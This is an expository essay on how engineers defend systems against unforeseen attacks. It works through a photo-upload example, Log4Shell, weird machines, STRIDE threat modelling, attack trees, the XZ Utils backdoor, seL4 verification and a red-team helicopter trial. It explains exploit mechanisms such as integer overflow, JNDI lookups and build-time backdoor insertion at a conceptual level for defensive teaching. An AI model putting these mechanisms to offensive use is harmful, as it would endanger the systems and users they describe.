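# How engineers design systems against attacks and failures no one has foreseen

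## What makes an attack or failure unforeseen

Security engineers design systems to keep working and keep information secret even when someone attacks them. Reliability engineers deal with many of the same problems when there is no attacker, such as when parts wear out, programmers make mistakes, or the power fails. Engineers in both fields know a great deal about attacks and failures that have already happened. It is harder to protect a system against an attack that nobody has invented yet, or a failure that nobody imagined when designing it.

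Engineers can sometimes protect a system against an attack or failure without foreseeing its cause. A shipbuilder who divides a hull into watertight compartments, for example, does not need to know what will make the hole. How widely this approach applies depends on what exactly nobody foresaw.

### A photograph service and some terms

For example, a web service might let people upload photographs. A front-end program checks who has logged in and accepts the file. A decoder, usually a third-party library, turns the compressed file into a grid of pixels. A resizer shrinks the grid, an encoder writes out the smaller picture, a database records the owner and caption, and a log records what happened. The most important security rule is that nobody sees a photograph without its owner's permission.

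Now suppose the decoder reads the width and height from the top of the file and multiplies them to work out how much memory to reserve. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. A greyscale picture listed as 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high needs 4,295,032,832 bytes. The result wraps round past zero to 65,536, so the decoder reserves only that many bytes and then writes the whole picture, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

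The careless multiplication is a *fault*, a defect in the system. The overwriting is a *failure*, the wrong behaviour that the defect causes. The failure may come years after the fault is introduced, because few pictures are that large. The fault is also a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security rule. An attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes carefully may be able to take over the decoder and read everyone's photographs. The crafted file is an *exploit*, an input or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the people who could fix the decoder do not know about it. Engineers also use that word for an exploit that relies on such a flaw.

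The *attack surface* of the service is all the points at which an attacker can send it input. These include the upload form, the caption, the file name and the line of text that a browser sends to identify itself. A *trust boundary* is a line in the design across which data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. One runs between the internet and the front end, and a careful designer draws another around the decoder. The *trusted computing base* is all the parts that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. It includes the operating system and the permission check, as well as the decoder if it runs with access to every user's pictures. The decoder is easy to overlook because shrinking pictures does not look like a security function.

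### Four kinds of unknown

The decoder's flaw is the mildest kind of unforeseen flaw, a new instance of a known class. Programmers have known for decades that software sometimes writes past the end of the memory it reserved, but they did not know that this decoder did so in this line of code. Defenders can act against all such writes without ever learning of this one.

Sometimes the class itself is new. The standard printing function of the C language takes a template, in which percent signs mark the places for values. One obscure directive makes the function write something to memory instead: the number of characters printed so far, at an address that the function picks up from the program's working storage. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, a history of attack techniques, recount that programmers did not commonly understand this. An attacker whose text ended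 up as the template could therefore write to memory at addresses the programmer had never anticipated. Code that a competent reviewer had passed turned out to be dangerous, and not one line of it had changed. (Spectre, the 2018 attack on the way processors guess ahead, gave hardware designers a similar surprise.)

In a third kind of failure, every part works as designed, but the combination causes harm. For example, the front end might resubmit any picture that takes longer than five seconds to resize, which is sensible because machines sometimes fail. The resizer might slow down when it is busy, as is normal. If resizing takes six seconds on a busy evening, the front end submits every picture twice, the doubled load slows the resizer further, and the service collapses.

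A failure can also go unforeseen because the specification omits something important. Phones often record where a photo was taken and store the location in the image file. If the specification for a resizing program asks for a smaller copy with all attached information preserved, a program that follows it exactly will keep the location, and users who post photos taken at home will reveal where they live. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification would not prevent this.

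### Log4Shell

Real cases rarely fit just one of these categories. Log4j is a free Java library, maintained by volunteers under the Apache Software Foundation, that programs use to write their logs. It supports *lookups*, which replace a marker made of a dollar sign and braces with a value, such as today's date. In July 2013, a user asked in Apache's public issue tracker for a new kind of lookup that would draw configuration values from the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a standard facility that fetches an object by name, if necessary from a server elsewhere on the network. The user only wanted a separate log file for each web application.

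The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, reports in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that the requester also supplied the code, which the Log4j team reviewed and accepted on 18 July 2013.

The trouble was that Log4j looked for markers in the messages that programs asked it to log, as well as in its configuration. In *Lookups*, a page of the Log4j manual, Goers describes the feature as a way to add values to the configuration, a description that doesn't mention messages. Another part of the manual did explain that messages were searched. Engineers at the software company Planview quoted that passage on their blog after tracing a slowdown to Log4j, which was trying to interpret placeholders in text that happened to contain them. Another user complained, in Apache's *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, that nobody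 knew which strings the library would interpret. The user asked for a switch and suggested that lookups should probably be off by default. Everyone treated this as a compatibility problem. Apache recorded a fix in version 2.7 but left the behaviour on by default.

An attacker only had to combine these facts. In the photograph service, for example, the attacker uploads a broken picture whose name contains a JNDI marker pointing to the attacker's own server. The front end rejects the picture and logs the name. Log4j finds the marker and performs the lookup, the attacker's server replies with code, and the machine keeping the log runs it.

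An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Details leaked on 9 December, and Apache released a fix the next day. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, by then called Log4Shell. The Board found no confirmed attack from before the leak, but it also found that many organisations do not collect the data that would show one. As part of the repair, the developers turned off lookups in messages by default. Apache's *Message lookups should be disabled by default* records that they had searched public code and found no sign of anyone using the feature.

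The Board lists a 2016 conference talk that showed how attackers could run arbitrary code through JNDI lookups, and a 2015 talk on a related danger. It concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who knew the security implications of JNDI could have caught the flaw in Log4j, but the volunteers had no such reviewer. The developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught it. The finding about 2013 deserves some caution, because a reviewer looking back already knows which feature to examine, and the earliest talk on the Board's list came two years later. From 2016 on, the case for calling the flaw unforeseen is much weaker, because the knowledge was public and nobody applied it to Log4j.

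Log4Shell arose from an interaction between parts that worked as documented, and from a gap in the specification, which did not settle whether the library could trust the text in a log message. After 2016, it was arguably also a new instance of a known class of vulnerability. Whether an attack or failure is unforeseen always depends on whose knowledge is being considered.

### Weird machines

The Log4Shell attacker supplied some code, but the target's own functions fetched and ran it. Bratus and colleagues argue that this reuse of the target's own code is the essence of exploitation. In the classic overflow attack, the program's copying loop writes the attacker's bytes into memory, and its return instruction jumps to them. In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer showed that an attacker could do without foreign code by arranging data so that code already in the target did what the attacker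 wanted. Others learned to chain snippets of existing code into long sequences. Bratus and colleagues call the result a *weird machine*, a computer inside the program, made from the program's own pieces, with an instruction set that nobody designed. The exploit is a program for that machine, and also a proof by example that the target can carry out a computation its builders thought impossible.

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* made the idea precise in 2017. It describes what the programmer meant to build as a finite-state machine, which is a set of permitted states with a rule that gives the next state for each input. A real computer can be in far more states than the design contains, because its memory can hold any pattern of bits. Some patterns represent an intended state, and others occur briefly on the way from one intended state to the next.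 The rest are *weird states*, which have no meaning in the design. When a flaw lets an attacker push the computer into a weird state, the program keeps running. It applies steps written for intended states to a state the programmer never planned for, and each further input selects the next step. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable starting point, entering a weird state and then feeding in inputs until a security rule is broken.

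Dullien tested the idea on a toy program that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and releases a secret to anyone who submits its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, and the security rule is that no attacker can do better than guessing, at odds of about one in 4.3 billion per try. He then allowed an imaginary attacker to pause the program at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory outside the processor's registers.

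One version of the program keeps its entries in a linked list, where each entry holds the location of the next. The attacker stores and withdraws a few entries to arrange the memory, then flips a bit in one of the stored locations so that the program reads an entry one cell too far along. The program now accepts the attacker's own stored secret as a password. While clearing the misaligned entry, it overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker submits that number and collects the victim's secret.

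The other version stores the entries in a plain table. Dullien proves that the bit flip helps an attacker of this version no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary requests would, which is negligible against 4.3 billion possible passwords. Both versions do the same job for honest users. The proof covers only a tiny program and a single flip, so it doesn't show how to secure a web browser, but it does show that the choice of data structure can determine whether a fault is exploitable.

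Dullien concludes that complexity helps the attacker, since more code generally means more instructions for the weird machine. He also concludes that blocking one technique is like banning one idiom in a programming language, because a programmer can usually find another way to write the same thing.

The formal account is also limited because it needs an intended machine to compare with the real one. Dullien admits that programmers often work from a specification that is badly incomplete or does not exist. The resizer that publishes home addresses never enters a weird state. It is hard to say whether Log4j did, because the manual described the behaviour. The looser version in Bratus and colleagues fits Log4Shell better, because it counts features as well as bugs among what an attacker can use.

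### Chance and the adversary

Suppose the photograph service handles a million uploads a day and has a fault that causes a failure only when one 32-bit field in a file holds one particular value. If that field varied at random, the service would run for nearly twelve years, on average, before this failure occurred. A reliability engineer could reasonably give the fault low priority, but an attacker who knows the value can cause the failure with the first file they upload.

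An attacker deliberately picks the worst input, which ordinary use would produce only by chance. Years of trouble-free running are therefore good evidence of how often a system crashes in ordinary use, but very poor evidence of what happens when someone is searching for a flaw. Attackers can also arrange coincidences inside the machine. Bratus and colleagues describe attacks that depend on two objects being next to each other in memory, which would look improbable to the programmer but which a careful series of inputs can bring about.

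A physical fault that normally happens by accident can become an attack if someone learns to cause it deliberately. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and engineers had long treated such flips as noise. Researchers then found that a program could cause them by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory, an effect called Rowhammer. Dullien, who helped build an attack that used it, recalls that a large part of the security community had been convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with random flips.

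An attacker picks the worst input they can find, which may not be the worst that exists. Searching takes time and skill, and much practical defence works by making the search longer or its reward smaller.

### Five answers and three disputes

In 1970 a US Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware reported on the security of computers that many users share. Two years later, in a study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson criticised the practice of letting a team break into a system, repairing the holes it had used and declaring the system secure. These repairs fix only the holes the team happened to find. Anderson wanted a mechanism that checks every access, that no user can tamper with, and that is small enough for people to analyse completely.

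In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gathered eight design principles:

- keep the protection mechanism simple;
- refuse access unless a rule grants it;
- check every access;
- do not rely on keeping the design secret;
- where possible, require two keys rather than one;
- give each part only the access that its task needs;
- let users share as little machinery as possible;
- make the protection easy to use correctly.

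"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) lists eight design principles for secure systems, which have remained useful because none is specific to one attack. The second, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless there is explicit permission. Applied to the logging library Log4j, it would have kept message lookups, the feature exploited in the 2021 Log4Shell attacks, off until a user turned them on.

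Engineers today use five approaches to deal with unforeseen attacks and failures. A team building the photograph service can try to foresee the attack by asking, before it writes any code, who might send a malicious picture and why. It can design out the flaw by writing the decoder in a language that does not allow writes outside reserved memory. It can find the flaw first by testing the decoder on millions of malformed files. It can contain the damage by running the decoder where it cannot reach the stored photographs. It can also control how the parts interact, for instance by limiting resubmissions.

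Competent teams do some of each but disagree about where the next month of work should go, and much of the disagreement comes from three questions of fact. The first is whether layers of containment fail independently. Using several layers is most useful if they do, because whatever defeats one then does not defeat the rest. The second is whether fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers to find. Hunting for flaws helps in the long run only if it does. The third is whether anyone can rule out a rare catastrophe before a system goes into use, or whether some assurances can come only from using the system and risking that catastrophe.

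## Threat modelling and the attacks it leaves out

A *threat model* states what a system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Engineers try to write one before the system is built, when the design is still easy to change. This may at first seem an odd way to prepare for attacks that nobody has foreseen.

Advocates of threat modelling point out that most attackers use methods that are already known. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft paper, listed attacks such as replaying a recorded bank transaction, forging an email, overrunning a buffer and requesting data from a server that doesn't check who is asking. All of these are still common. Honest customers never need the sequence numbers that prevent replay, so a designer who hasn't thought of the attack will probably leave them out, and the design will allow it.

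Advocates also argue that threat modelling does not require genius. Adam Shostack, who led threat modelling at Microsoft, wrote in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that the company's method was effective at finding design flaws and that non-experts could use it. A Microsoft consultant claimed in *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) that every customer engagement, "bar none", had turned up insecure design issues, though consultants who sell the exercise have an interest in reporting that it works. In 2020 fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough.

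### The method on the photograph service

The team begins with a *data-flow diagram*, which shows how information moves through the system. Its elements are outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The photograph service has one outside party, the user. It has two processes, the front end and the image program, if the decoder, resizer and encoder count as one program. It has three stores, for pictures, database records and logs. Six flows connect these parts, counting two-way traffic as one flow.

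Next the team marks the trust boundaries, here the one between the user and the front end and the one around the image program.

The team then looks for threats with the six categories that Kohnfelder and Garg proposed, whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example in the photograph service | A usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user or program | Logs in with a stolen password | Require a second login step |
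| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Replaces a stranger's picture | Restrict which programs can write to the store |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Uploads an illegal picture and blames someone else | Keep a log that users cannot alter |
| Information disclosure | Reads data they have no right to see | Changes a number in a web address and gets a stranger's picture | Check permission on every request |
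| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Uploads a tiny file that unpacks into an enormous picture | Limit the size of pictures |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers reserved for someone more trusted | Sends a picture that takes over the decoder | Keep the decoder away from stored pictures |

Not every category applies to every element. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen set out a version in which an outside party can spoof or repudiate, a process is open to all six threats, and flows and stores are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. That gives the photograph service 2 + 12 + 9 + 18 = 41 pairs of element and category to consider. A team short of time starts with the elements that meet at a trust boundary, because an attacker's data enters there.

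Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* explains that the categories are useful mainly because each one points to its own set of defences. It also acknowledges that they overlap. An attacker who takes over the decoder has elevated their privileges and can then read or change pictures, so the threat belongs in at least three rows. The overlap does little harm as long as somebody records the threat in one of them.

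Finally, the team ranks the threats by likelihood and damage and chooses a response to each. Anyone with a browser can change a number in a web address, and doing so might expose every picture, so that threat ranks near the top. An oversized picture that stops the service for ten minutes ranks lower. The team can remove the feature, add a defence, pass the risk to a supplier or accept it. Kohnfelder and Garg allowed Microsoft's teams to leave some denial-of-service threats alone because they are so hard to stop, provided the teams identified them and gave their reasons.

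### Finding the cheapest attack

STRIDE produces a list of threats, but many attacks take several steps. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) proposed drawing them as a tree with the attacker's goal at the top. An attacker needs to complete only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of the branches below an AND node. If each step has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

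Suppose an attacker wants to see one particular user's private photographs. With invented costs, the tree might look like this:

- See the user's photographs (OR)
  - Log in as the user (AND): $2,300
    - Steal the password: $300
    - Intercept the code sent to the user's phone: $2,000
  - Go through the decoder (AND): $65,000
    - Find and exploit a flaw in it: $60,000
    - Get from the decoder to the stored pictures: $5,000
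  - Bribe an employee who has access: $20,000

The cheapest attack costs min(2,300, 65,000, 20,000) = $2,300. If the company replaces phone codes with hardware keys that cost an attacker $50,000 to bypass, logging in costs $50,300 and the cheapest attack becomes the $20,000 bribe. Money spent on the decoder makes no difference to this attacker until both other routes cost more than $65,000. Schneier's example of a safe shows the same thing. Raising an employee's pay increased the cost of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cost of the cheapest attack rose only to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs.

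The answer depends heavily on the goal at the top. An attacker who wants everyone's photographs cannot sensibly steal a million passwords at $2,300 each. The bribe and the decoder are the realistic options, and the decoder has the advantage that the attacker doesn't have to approach anyone in person.

Overlooking an alternative attack can never make the system look cheaper to attack than it is, because adding an item to a list can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged. Even if every cost in the tree is right, the company learns only that the cheapest attack costs *at most* $2,300, when it wanted a lower bound. Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack, and he recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, possibly over several months.

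### How well people do it

Scandariato and colleagues measured how many threats people overlook. Over three years they asked 57 master's students in computer science to apply STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. After several lectures on the method, the students worked in small teams, using a published catalogue of twelve trees of typical threats. The researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and checked each team's report against them.

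In the first two years, the average team reported 26 threats, 21 correct and 5 wrong, and overlooked 39. Four teams in the third year, working on a version with login and access controls, did slightly worse. Overall, 19 to 24 per cent of the reported threats were wrong, and the teams overlooked 64 to 69 per cent of the threats that applied. Results varied widely, from a team that found 53 threats and missed 2 to one that found 8 and missed 52. The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found. The students did not find the method hard, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

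Beginners under time pressure may be a poor guide to professionals, although these students had more training in threat modelling than most of Microsoft's practitioners, who by Shostack's account had two hours at most. A bigger limitation is that the study could count a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue the students were using. The figures therefore measure how thoroughly people apply a known list, and people would presumably miss a larger share of unforeseen attacks.

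The same study has a more encouraging observation about the third-year teams, who wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they did not consider that a faulty program might let someone get round the access rules, so they planned nothing for that case. Afterwards, they asked for second lines of protection, such as audit records, input checks, and encryption of stored data in case an insider bypassed the rules. Those protections would also work against some attacks the teams had not listed. But there were only four teams and no comparison group, and people who spend dozens of hours on a system may well improve their requirements whatever method they use.

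*The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, reports a 2017 study of 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's government networks. The researchers taught them a method called Center of Gravity, in which an analyst identifies the asset on which everything else depends, works out what that asset needs, and asks what could take those things away. After an hour's class, each person applied the method to their own job, taking 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 measures. By their own account, a third were new and nearly another third improved on something the city already had.

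Over the next 120 days, a newly required second login step stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts. The city put 1,331 new sensors on machines it had not been monitoring, and the sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts. It also invited outside researchers to attack one of its web services for a day, and they found three previously unknown vulnerabilities.

These are good results for about two hours of each person's time, but they do not show that the staff foresaw anything new. Second login steps and sensors were standard advice in 2017, as Stevens and colleagues acknowledge. Surprisingly, the organisation followed the official standards but had not already adopted these measures. Outsiders found the three vulnerabilities by searching for them. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much the method contributed beyond giving the staff time and permission to think about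 security.

Threat modelling is less orderly in most organisations than in textbooks. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations. Most of the organisations used STRIDE loosely, as a prompt for discussion. Interviewees agreed that threat models need regular revision but seldom revised them. They often examined systems already in use, when it was too late to fix some design flaws, and the diagrams they started from were usually out of date. One interviewee found that teams given a worked example repeated its threats and stopped looking for others.

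A language model might reduce the number of listed threats that people overlook when they get bored with a catalogue. Two recent evaluations test only whether models can label threats that researchers supply. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assign STRIDE categories to six network threats given by name. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) also uses six threats, to compare general models with models trained on security and telecommunications text. A more useful test would check whether a model can find a real flaw in a design without a hint.

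### The missing arrow and the trusted maintainer

The main objection to threat modelling is that a list of threats contains only what the people writing it can imagine. Log4Shell shows one way a threat gets left out. A team drawing a diagram of the photograph service in 2015 would have included an arrow from the front end to the log, and perhaps worried that someone might tamper with the log. But hardly anyone knew that the logging library could connect to an attacker's server, so the team would not have drawn an arrow for that connection. The Manifesto defines threat modelling as analysing "representations of a system", and the team could have applied all six categories perfectly to every element in its diagram and still missed an attack that used a connection the diagram left out.

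XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that is part of most Linux systems, is a harder case. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022 other accounts, which may well have belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the official releases.

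The XZ release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden its code in files that looked like damaged test data. A script included in the packaged release, but missing from the public source repository, added the code to the library during the build. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but several Linux distributions had modified it to report its status to the system, and that change indirectly loaded the XZ library. On those systems, anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the server without logging in.

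Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor by accident. While measuring the database's performance, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several distributions but not their main stable releases.

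The photograph service could easily have run on such a machine, and its team would have had no reason to include a compression library in the diagram of its login system. Even if they had, every file would have come from the right person through the right channel. STRIDE has a category for someone who impersonates a maintainer, but it would not have applied to Jia Tan, who was a maintainer.

The idea behind the attack had been available for 25 years. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg described rogue administrators and abuse of trust by software suppliers. They put both outside the six categories, among threats that software alone could not fully address, and wrote that Microsoft could do very little about an administrator who turned rogue. That same year, Schneier wrote that an attack tree could reveal assumptions, such as that nobody could bribe the programmers of the email encryption program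 PGP. Engineers mostly assumed such people could be trusted because they did not know what to do about the threat. Writing "any library's maintainer may be hostile" in a threat model takes a minute, but a service may depend on hundreds of libraries, and its team cannot investigate everyone who works on them.

### Modelling the loss instead of the technique

Defenders of threat modelling reply, with good reason, that a team can assume an attacker already controls some part of the system instead of trying to list every way in. The team can then ask what the attacker would gain and which boundary would still block them.

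If the decoder can read every stored picture, an attacker who controls it can too. The team can respond by giving the decoder one picture at a time and no network connection. That limits the damage from the overflow, from a hostile maintainer of the decoding library and from techniques nobody has thought of yet. Assuming that the attacker already controls the decoder sets the cost of taking it over to zero in the attack tree. The decoder branch then costs $5,000 instead of $65,000, which makes it cheaper than the bribe. Most of the work is therefore needed on the $5,000 step from the decoder to the pictures, which had looked like a detail.

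The same question would have helped with XZ. The program that accepts remote logins has full control of the machine, so an attacker who subverts it gains that control. A team that recognised this could have allowed connections to the program only from an internal network, without ever having heard of Jia Tan. An outsider with the secret key would then have had to break into that network first.

To judge whether a boundary would hold, the team also has to decide what to assume the attacker knows. The usual answer comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist in Paris who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy captures everything but the key. A key is easy to change after a leak, but a design that thousands of people use is hard to keep secret and expensive to replace. The photograph service's team therefore can't rely on outsiders not knowing which decoder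 it uses or how it numbers its pictures. Jia Tan had certainly studied the design closely, including a modification to OpenSSH that many of its users had never heard of. The backdoor itself followed Kerckhoffs's rule. After Freund's report, anyone could study how it worked, but they still couldn't use it without the key.

A team can plan for one part of a system being compromised only if it can still trust another part. If it assumes that the operating system is hostile too, it can't rely on any boundary on that machine, so every threat model ends with a list of things the team has decided to trust. The team can be wrong about these, as hardware designers were before Spectre. A threat model built around attackers also tends to miss harm that needs no attacker. For example, a front end that resubmits pictures that are slow to process until the service collapses is acting within its permissions.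 Engineers look for that kind of failure with other methods, such as STPA, which examines how the parts of a system control one another.

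## Removing whole classes of flaw by design and proof

A threat model can list only the attacks that someone on the team thinks of. Some engineers try to avoid this limit by building the system so that the flaw an exploit needs cannot exist. Every exploit of the overflow in the photograph service's decoder depends on the program writing outside the memory it reserved. If the decoder cannot do that, none of those exploits will work, including ones no one has thought of yet.

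The guarantee covers only the kind of flaw the team has defined, and only in some parts of the system. Most arguments about this approach concern how large those parts can be and what they depend on.

### Keeping the trusted part small

A security rule depends on every line of the trusted computing base. Google (2022) reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in many of Android's C and C++ components. At one per thousand lines, a trusted computing base of 10 million lines would contain about 10,000 vulnerabilities, while one of 10,000 lines would contain about ten, few enough that a determined team could hope to remove them all.

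The *kernel* of an operating system has full control of the machine, so one bug in it can undo every protection above it. The Linux kernel, which includes device drivers, file systems and network code, has tens of millions of lines. A *microkernel* keeps only the functions that need full control, such as switching between programs and passing messages among them. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, so an attacker who takes over the file system gets the file system's access but not control of the whole machine.

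Giving the photograph service's decoder one picture at a time has a similar effect, because it removes a large third-party library from the trusted computing base for everyone else's pictures.

### Security against every attacker with limited computing power

Cryptographers can make precise claims about attacks that nobody has invented. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of secure encryption that covers any attacker with limited computing power, rather than listing attacks. It leads to a game that no such attacker should be able to win much more often than by guessing.

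Suppose the photograph service encrypts the pictures it stores. One standard version of the game goes like this:

1. A referee picks a secret key and flips a coin.
2. The attacker sends the referee two pictures of the same size.
3. The referee encrypts the first picture if the coin came up heads and the second if it came up tails, and returns the result.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as time allows, with the same key and coin, and then guesses the coin.

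An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is defined as ε = Pr[win] − 1/2. The encryption is secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, whatever method the attacker uses.

Nobody can test a scheme against every possible attacker, so cryptographers use a *reduction*, a way to use any successful attacker to solve a problem they believe is too hard. For example, let F be a function that uses a secret key k to turn a number into a 128-bit block. To encrypt a 128-bit piece of a picture, m, the service takes a number i that it has never used before and stores i together with m ⊕ F_k(i), where ⊕ flips each bit of m for which the matching bit of F_k(i) is 1. Cryptographers assume that nobody without the key can feasibly tell F's outputs from random blocks.

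Suppose an attacker A wins the game with advantage ε. We can use A to build a program B that tests whether a sealed box contains F with a secret key or a truly random function. B runs the game as the referee, using the box wherever the real referee would use F. B outputs "F" if A guesses the coin correctly and "random" otherwise.

- If the box contains F, A is playing the real game, so B answers "F" with probability 1/2 + ε.
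- If the box contains a random function, fresh random bits mask every piece of every picture. The replies reveal nothing about the coin, so B answers "F" with probability exactly 1/2.

The difference is (1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε, so B can distinguish F from random exactly as well as A can break the encryption. If nobody can do the first, nobody can do the second, by any method. (Most services use the cipher AES for F. This adds a tiny correction, because AES never gives the same output for two different inputs under one key.)

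The reduction assumes that AES output looks random to anyone without the key, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers believe it because many capable people have spent decades failing to show otherwise. But the whole field can study this one question, and the answer applies to every system that uses AES in this way.

The game also fixes what the attacker can see, and a real attacker may see more. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay described an attack on a widely used encryption method that is secure in the game above. Some servers revealed whether a decrypted message ended in correctly formatted filler. An attacker could work out a message's contents without the key by sending altered versions of it and watching for errors. The proof was still correct, because the referee in the game never decrypts anything for the attacker. Cryptographers already had a harder game in which the referee does decrypt messages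 for the attacker, and designers have since mostly moved to schemes that are secure in that game.

### The seL4 proof

Formal verification aims for the same generality by proving mathematically that a program or design meets a written specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel whose developers in Sydney completed the main proof in 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how they did it.

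The researchers began with an abstract specification, which defines what each kernel operation does but not how. A second description contains the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C program itself. They proved that the C program does only what the second description allows, and that the second description allows only what the abstract specification allows. This relationship is called *refinement*. An automatic tool later extended the proof to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. People supplied the ideas for the main proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

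Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 *invariants*, facts that are true before and after every operation. One is that any reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the right type. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker can't push the kernel into one of Dullien's weird states, because every state it reaches corresponds to one in the specification. The kernel never crashes, gets stuck in a loop or overruns a buffer, whatever a program asks it to do.

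The specification could still allow something harmful, so the researchers also proved limits on what it allows. They showed that if the administrator sets up the access rules suitably, no program can gain more access than the rules give it, change data without permission, or learn about another program's data without permission.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. On ARM processors, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct, along with 1,200 lines that start the system. It assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts. It also assumes that devices with direct access to memory, which often include network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof needs a further assumption, that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, and the developers openly state that it does not. A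 program that measures how long operations take may still learn something it shouldn't. The seL4 project also warns that not every proof covers every type of processor.

The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. The proof was useful even before it was complete. Student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to other hardware had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before work on proving that code began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were ordinary slips such as typing mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

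### The helicopter trial

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether a small verified kernel could protect a large system that was mostly unverified. Its programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), used several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a *red team*, professionals hired to attack the system, took over the original version of the helicopter's system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by seL4's developers, reports that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

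Boeing's engineers then ran the software of the mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground, on top of seL4. They divided the software into parts that could communicate only through a few fixed channels. They wrote the parts that handled encryption and commands from the ground in a language that prevents memory errors. They left the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities.

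In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a crew aboard, while the red team attacked it. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given them full control of the camera's copy of Linux, as if they had already broken in. A second attack used a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight. According to DARPA, the pilots couldn't tell the difference between flying this version and the old one.

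The trial was a hard test because the attackers did not have to find the first hole. But it involved one aircraft and a red team with limited time, and the programme's designers did not claim to resist radio jamming. The trial also didn't test a well-made but unverified kernel, which might have survived the same attacks, so it can't separate the benefit of the proof from the benefit of dividing up the software. The proof should matter most against attackers who are better than this red team.

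The method also works only for rules that dividing the system into parts can enforce by itself. In the photograph service, it could stop a captured decoder from reading other people's pictures, but it would not show that the front end checks the right person's permission.

### Three ways to stop the decoder's stray write

Few teams have the resources for a proof like seL4's, but many can get memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory outside the objects it is allowed to use. Memory safety would prevent the stray write in the photograph service's decoder, which starts at the first byte after the 65,536 that the decoder reserves.

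In Rust, a programming language that reached its first stable version in 2015, the program stores the length of the reserved memory. Before the decoder writes to position n, the program checks that n is less than 65,536, unless the compiler can work out that the check is unnecessary. The careless multiplication may still wrap round, because Rust's default settings catch this in test versions but not in released ones. If it does, the check fails at position 65,536 and the program stops, so an attacker can crash the decoder but can't take it over this way. The compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory, and rejects code that might use the memory after giving it up. Programmers can bypass some of these rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, which they need for jobs such as controlling hardware.

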